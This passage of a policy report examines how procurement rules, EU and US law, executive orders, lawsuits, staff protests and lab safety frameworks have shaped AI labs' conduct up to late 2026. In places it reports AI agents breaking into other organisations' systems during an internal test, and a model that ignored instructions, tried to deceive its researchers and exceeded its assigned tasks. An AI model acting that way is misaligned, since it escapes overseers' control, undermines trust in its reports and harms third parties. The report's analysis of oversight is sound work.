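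Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints about the June version, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

GSA issued its final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. For now it is a "class deviation", a policy that applies to contracts before the agency completes formal rulemaking. Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that GSA dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and can suspend its use at any time.

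Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, said "Hallelujah" when most of the "unbiased AI" wording was dropped, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). She considered the requirement unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the result a better balance but warned that officials could still use the remaining language to coerce suppliers. That risk is real because an agency that can suspend a model at any time doesn't need to prove that the supplier broke a rule.

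A lab's usage policy is safer under the final clause than it would have been under the March draft but, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause still overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service wherever they conflict with it.

| Term | Effect on safeguards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the supplier's policies | Removes limits | Draft of March 2026; GSA narrowed the licence in June |
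| Notice within seven days if guardrails weaken | Adds a warning, but does not forbid the change | In force since October 2026 |
| Usage policy and model or system card supplied before purchase | Adds information | In force since December 2025 |
| Tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Could push either way, depending on the official | In force since October 2026 |
| Right to suspend a model at any time | Could push either way | In force since October 2026 |

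### State and European purchasing terms

California and the European Union have used purchasing more directly to manage risk. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to write rules for buying generative AI, and the state published guidelines in March 2024. Agencies have to assess the risks before they buy, and bidders have to disclose any generative AI in what they are selling. These rules make officials consider harm to the public at the right time, but they mostly govern how the state uses a model rather than how the lab builds it.

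European public buyers can use model contract clauses that a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a public benefit. It requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, in line with the EU AI Act. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that puts them in a contract can enforce them like any other term.

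Of all these purchasing terms, the European clauses come closest to a general demand for safety. But a city usually buys a finished product from a software company, which pays a lab for access to the model. The clauses then bind the software company but not the lab, which never signed them. To bind the lab, the software company would have to negotiate matching terms, and like the 200-person American firm, it will often be offered only a standard click-through agreement.

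## What laws and government orders have changed

A law applies to labs whether or not they agree to it, unlike a purchasing clause, which binds only the companies that sign the contract. In 2023, Italy became the first western European country to restrict ChatGPT.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the Garante also thought OpenAI had told people too little about the data it collected and lacked a sufficient legal basis for training models on that data. OpenAI then cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy.

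The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- explain on its website how ChatGPT used personal data, and show Italians the notice before they signed up;
- let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, or delete the data if it could not correct them;
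- ask users their age immediately, and introduce a proper age check by 30 September;
- run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it became unavailable there. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added a way to have inaccurate information erased, and given all European users a form to opt out of having their chats used for training. It also said it would check Italian users' ages when they signed up.

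The order is the best explanation for these changes, which closely match the Garante's list and arrived two days before its deadline. OpenAI may already have been planning something for consumers, since it had stopped training on its API customers' data by default a month earlier. But it had made that earlier change because business customers were valuable to it, and it took a regulator to get consumers similar protection.

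OpenAI changed ChatGPT as well as its privacy policy, but some of the changes were awkward to use. ThePrint reports that people who objected to training on their data had to provide detailed personal information, including prompts showing that ChatGPT had processed it. The Garante later alleged that OpenAI never ran the information campaign.

### Why the Italian fine failed

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a new six-month campaign. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled both penalties because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction.

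European privacy law gives a company one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base. The judge held that Italy should then have passed the case to Ireland.

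The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the underlying breaches were hard to dispute. Ireland's regulator may take up the case, but critics have long accused it of being slow. According to the privacy group noyb, Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies (PPC Land, 2026), though billions of euros of those fines are still under appeal.

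Italy got most of what it wanted from OpenAI with an order that lasted four weeks, because OpenAI lost its Italian users until it complied. Italy also imposed a fine, which took 20 months and achieved nothing, since OpenAI could appeal against it while ChatGPT operated as usual.

Ireland's regulator has also had more success by stepping in early. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the regulator's request. It went ahead about a year later.

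### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

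The Act describes these duties only in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A lab that follows the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework. By the time it releases a model, it also sends a report on the model's risks and how it was tested, normally in part by outside evaluators. The public sees much less of this. The lab itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can release the model without waiting for approval.

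OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Labs that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The code is therefore not entirely voluntary, but the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, since Meta kept selling in Europe without signing.

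### The first months of European enforcement

For the first year, the EU could not penalise a lab for breaking these rules. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Office can fine a lab just for refusing to provide information.

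The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, which makes it small relative to a fast-growing lab's current sales. Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could have faced in 2026 was about $138 million. That equals a day and a half of sales at its rate in the first half of 2026. Losing access to the European market would hurt it far more than the fine.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. In October the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions about their agents' break-ins at other organisations that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο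 ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that a company has put on the European market, and OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test. The office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, fewer than some labs employ on safety alone.

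The best evidence that the Act has changed a lab's conduct is OpenAI's report to the EU about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI made under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Even this evidence is uncertain, because OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". No lab is yet publicly known to have delayed a model or strengthened a safeguard because the AI Office told it to.

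Other parts of the Act are running late. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact for enforcement. But the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

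### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after several large technology companies opposed it. In 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and protect staff who warn of catastrophic risks.

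Under SB 53, a lab can still weaken its framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have covered Google's weapons pledge, which concerned its choice of customers.

Since 2026, SB 53 has legally required labs to follow their own safety frameworks, which were previously promises. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so a lab with a vague framework has less to obey. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not.

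SB 53 also requires labs to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines those incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, so an agent that breaks into another company's systems may not qualify unless it also deceives its developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it has not changed anything yet. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

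| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | No such power in the law | No such power in the law |

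The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was taking in $1 million every 26 minutes. SB 53 probably has more effect through publicity and whistleblowers, since a court ruling that a lab broke a safety law would worry its customers and investors.

### The American orders of June 2026

The US government went much further in June 2026, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. Developers could then volunteer to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement.

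The order made an existing arrangement more formal and more secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

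The government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold for danger. Amazon's report may be accurate, but Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, which is a good reason to want a published test.

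The legal basis was weak too. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, export law applies only awkwardly to a chatbot's answers. The government might instead have put the models themselves on its list of controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that was due to create a category for model weights.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said this was "at the request of the US government". On 8 July the administration approved a general release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

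This is strong evidence that a government can change a lab's release plans, because OpenAI announced that it had changed its plan and explained why. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The delay lasted only 12 days, and it is hard to tell whether it made anyone safer. It was worthwhile if the government or the partners found a flaw that OpenAI then fixed, but it achieved very little if officials only needed time to decide.

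The system remained in place after both episodes. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether a lab may also share a model with foreign governments. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises Trump, but the complaint about secrecy is not partisan. Some people in the industry would now prefer regulation like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Their preference is reasonable because companies can plan for strict rules more easily than for secret ones.

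### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

The suit is less than three weeks old, so it can't explain any precautions that OpenAI took over the summer, although fear of being sued may have contributed. SB 53 holds a lab to its own published framework. The suit matters mainly because a court that accepted California's argument could hold a lab responsible for harm it should have foreseen, regardless of that framework. This would give labs a reason to be careful about dangers that no legislature has listed.

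But lawsuits are slow and come after the harm. OpenAI could settle without admitting anything, or win because the state can't show that better safeguards would have stopped the agents. The Italian case also shows that a company can defeat a penalty without answering the main accusation.

### Repeal, delay and other motives

Governments withdraw rules about as readily as companies withdraw promises. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders because a legislature has to vote in public, but the EU's delays show that legislators will still give way to pressure from industry.

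Labs also influence the rules before they take effect. Independent experts wrote the European code, but they consulted the companies throughout, and signatories now sit on a task force that discusses how to apply it. Anthropic supported SB 53. A lab that already publishes a safety framework loses little by supporting a law that requires one, and the law may burden competitors that don't publish one. This influence isn't necessarily bad for the public, since regulators need the labs' technical knowledge, and a modest rule that every lab follows may be better than a strict one that never passes. But New York legislators removed a ban on releasing dangerous models, the provision that would have constrained the labs most.

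A more serious problem with the June orders is that nobody outside the government can tell whether the administration acted out of concern for safety or hostility to Anthropic, because it has published neither its evidence nor its standard. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain risk designation when it restricted the company's models. Conner concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos for legitimate reasons. The James Madison Institute warns that any such "regulatory choke point" will become "a tool of political power". A published standard and a right of appeal would reduce that danger without stopping the government from acting quickly in an emergency.

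### Compared with protest and purchasing

| Pressure | Time until something changed | Who had to comply | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order | Four weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI still offered a training opt-out in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than four years from proposal to the first duties on models | Every developer selling general-purpose models in the EU | In force, with other parts delayed |
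| SB 53 | Nearly two years, counting the vetoed bill | All large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| Export controls | Almost immediately | Anthropic | 19 days |
| Staff protest over Maven | About three months | Google | The contract ended, but the weapons pledge lasted under seven years |
| Backlash to OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Three days | OpenAI | Since March 2026 |
| Suppliers' objections to the GSA clause | About three months | The US government | The narrower licence dates from June 2026 |

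Statutes are the slowest of these ways to change how a lab deploys its models, but they also bind the lab's rivals. Google's staff could never assure their managers that competitors would face the same limits. An order against one company, like a protest against one, does not bind its rivals. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, its customers could turn to OpenAI, at least for models that the government had not yet restricted.

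The statutes have mostly changed what labs document and whom they inform. The changes to products and releases came from officials who blocked a service or were ready to, as in Italy and Washington. Protesters can't block a service, but they often demanded more. In the Maven letter, Google employees asked the company to give up a whole line of business, and for a while Google partly did. No law on general-purpose models has yet required as much of a lab.

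## What has changed the labs' safety policies

California and the EU can hold a lab to its safety framework, but the lab still decides most of what goes into it. Since 2023 the labs have rewritten these frameworks many times, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser. The timing and wording of the changes give some idea of who influenced them.

### How a safety framework works

A framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of its kind, they worked roughly like this:

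1. The lab names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with modest training to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, and chooses tests to show when a model is getting close.
3. It decides which protections a model past the threshold needs, against both misuse and theft.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab puts those protections in place or holds the model back.

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The gap was much smaller than one Anthropic would have considered clearly dangerous, but the company could no longer rule out the danger. It released the model with stricter safeguards called ASL-3, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

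Anthropic (2026) says the framework led it to build those filters. That is believable, because no law required the filters and few customers would have paid for them. But Anthropic also weakened the framework eight days before the release, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

In the table, "stricter" means that a change limits the lab or exposes it to more scrutiny.

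| Date | Lab | Change | Direction | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | First framework, with a promise to pause | Stricter | Promises to the White House |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | First framework | Stricter | Anthropic's framework, British summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework | Stricter | Rivals' frameworks, summit in Seoul days later |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Frees former staff to criticise it | Stricter | Resignations and a press report |
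| Feb 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | First frameworks | Stricter | Deadline agreed in Seoul |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them | Looser | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards | Stricter | Its own tests |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause, adds regular risk reports | Looser on release, stricter on disclosure | Competition, no federal law |
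| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Stricter | Its own tests, the Hugging Face attack |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Stricter | The same attack, a White House accord |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Gives outside evaluators narrower access | Stricter | Anthropic's pledge, the same accord |

### The first frameworks and the government summits

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its November summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI published its first framework that December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before a second summit opened in Seoul.

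Anthropic says its own framework encouraged both companies to adopt theirs. It probably did, since the frameworks have much the same structure, but the summits could equally explain the timing.

The cause is clearer for the labs that published safety frameworks later. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of that month, more than a year after Anthropic. The governments' deadline is by far the best explanation, although no company faced a fine for missing it and several other signatories missed it.

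Legislators later turned the practice into law, so labs and lawmakers have influenced each other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

### OpenAI's disputes with its staff in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

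On 17 May, Vox revealed that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, putting at risk about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within a week OpenAI had removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, except those it had promised not to criticise in return.

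OpenAI almost certainly dropped the clause because of the Vox report, which relied on former staff. No law required this and no customer had asked for it, and the company acted days after the public found out. The concession was also easy to make, since it did not delay a model or lose a sale.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to:

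- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

No lab publicly accepted the whole list, but OpenAI published its policy on how staff can raise concerns. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and its October framework promised not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns. The dispute at OpenAI had helped to change Anthropic's written policy on what staff may say, but not on how it tests its models.

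### Whether the labs kept their promises

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House. They broke the eight promises into specific checks and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

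A company that scores zero may still have protected its weights, since there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. But the public can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to slow down, has outside experts grade the labs, partly from a questionnaire. In its answers, OpenAI listed several outside groups that had tested both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute's December 2025 grades were C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, and in the D range for Meta and xAI. These grades measure how careful a lab is, so a lab that promised very little and kept its promises could still get a D.

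Labs have not kept all their safety promises. At the Bletchley summit, leading labs agreed that governments should test their models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed British testers anything close to this. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google said it was keeping those promises.

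### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The biggest reversal came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training even if its rivals did not. Its safety framework had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 of the framework separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

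One of Anthropic's three reasons was that its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

It also argued that a company can't provide the strongest protections on its own. It cited RAND, a research institute, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

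The last reason was that governments had moved slowly while rivals kept going. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Competition best explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trouble with the tests is a poor argument for dropping it, since a lab that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to wait, and Anthropic itself took the cautious view with Opus 4. The argument about security is stronger, because a lab that can't continue until it meets an impossible security requirement has in effect promised to stop, but the original promise was meant to make Anthropic stop. Anthropic had become less willing to do so while others continued, and its *Responsible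 Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The Pentagon's ultimatum probably did not prompt version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, although the new version took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei the ultimatum. The Pentagon's demands concerned military uses, not pausing training, and such an extensive rewrite had probably taken months. There is no sign that customers or staff campaigned for the change.

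Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. The policy change is also hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and 15 other companies made in Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

In return, Anthropic promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". There has already been some disagreement over what the reports say. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of the first report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

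According to Anthropic's list of versions, the framework had reached version 3.3 by 26 May, the fourth version in about three months. None of the laws that drew on these frameworks requires a pause, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking them.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

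The tests are the immediate cause. Customers and campaigners had never seen the model, so they could hardly have demanded that OpenAI withhold it, and no regulator is known to have objected to it.

It is harder to say why OpenAI's standard was high enough for the model to fail. Two months earlier, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and reports of other agents ignoring their instructions had appeared every week or two since late August. The EU had also just gained the power to fine labs, so another incident could have cost OpenAI money as well as embarrassing it.

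OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since business customers would have noticed an agent that exceeded its permissions. Doing so hurt the company relatively little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a better model. The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but it would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had been behind its rivals at the time and had nothing else to sell.

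### Outside evaluators get inside

For years, outside groups mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in getting more access, but its argument is right about this incident, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test.

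In September 2026, Amodei called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and said that Anthropic would do so even if the others did not. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. That month the labs also signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. A month later OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's terms for METR differ from OpenAI's terms for Apollo.

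| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| What the lab can cut from reports | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
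| Can the evaluator say what the cuts did? | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo needs that right because it can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

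Anthropic's evaluators also work under limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, a wider right than the one it described in October.

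In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before labs arranged reviews like this, an outsider would rarely have known enough to dispute a lab's judgement of its own models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has close social ties to lab staff and too few people, and because Anthropic can end its access at any time. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on access, since a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

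The Hugging Face attack probably explains why both labs moved when they did. Competition explains much of OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. Seven months earlier, competition had led Anthropic to drop a promise, because stopping work would have let rivals get ahead. Letting in a few evaluators takes little time and makes a rival that refuses look worse. The White House accord may also have influenced OpenAI, which presents its programme as a way of fulfilling it, but the public evidence doesn't show how much was due to the accord and how much to competition.

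### Campaigns about safety policies

The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's campaign group, tracked whether companies were keeping their Seoul promises. xAI's framework of February 2025 was a draft, which the company had said it would finish within three months. In May, the group pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline, and the press reported it. xAI published a full framework on 20 August.

The EU's rules are a better explanation than the campaign for why xAI published its safety framework, though the campaign may have helped. xAI let three months pass after the criticism, but published the framework within three weeks of signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires one.

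In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a much larger campaign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that safety researchers signed the statement alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

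The charge about racing is fair, and Anthropic had more or less conceded it in February when it said it would not stop alone. The word "quietly" is a less fair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced in a long post where it admitted what had gone wrong. The word better describes the narrowing of the security standard in May 2025.

The organisers published the statement on 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The shares rose on their first day. They had no earlier market price, so nobody can tell whether they would have risen further without the statement.

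Anthropic has not announced any change to its framework since, and the statement did not call for one. It calls on people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but doesn't name a test, a threshold or a pledge that Anthropic should restore. Johnston signed it even though the Midas Project is modelled on animal welfare campaigns, which depend on specific demands. The statement fits Johnston's warning that labs that are more open attract more criticism, since Meta and xAI get worse safety grades than Anthropic but have not faced a similar statement.

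### From staff letters to law

When the "right to warn" letter appeared in June 2024, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, an AI bill that would have required safety testing and protected whistleblowers. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Newsom to sign it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

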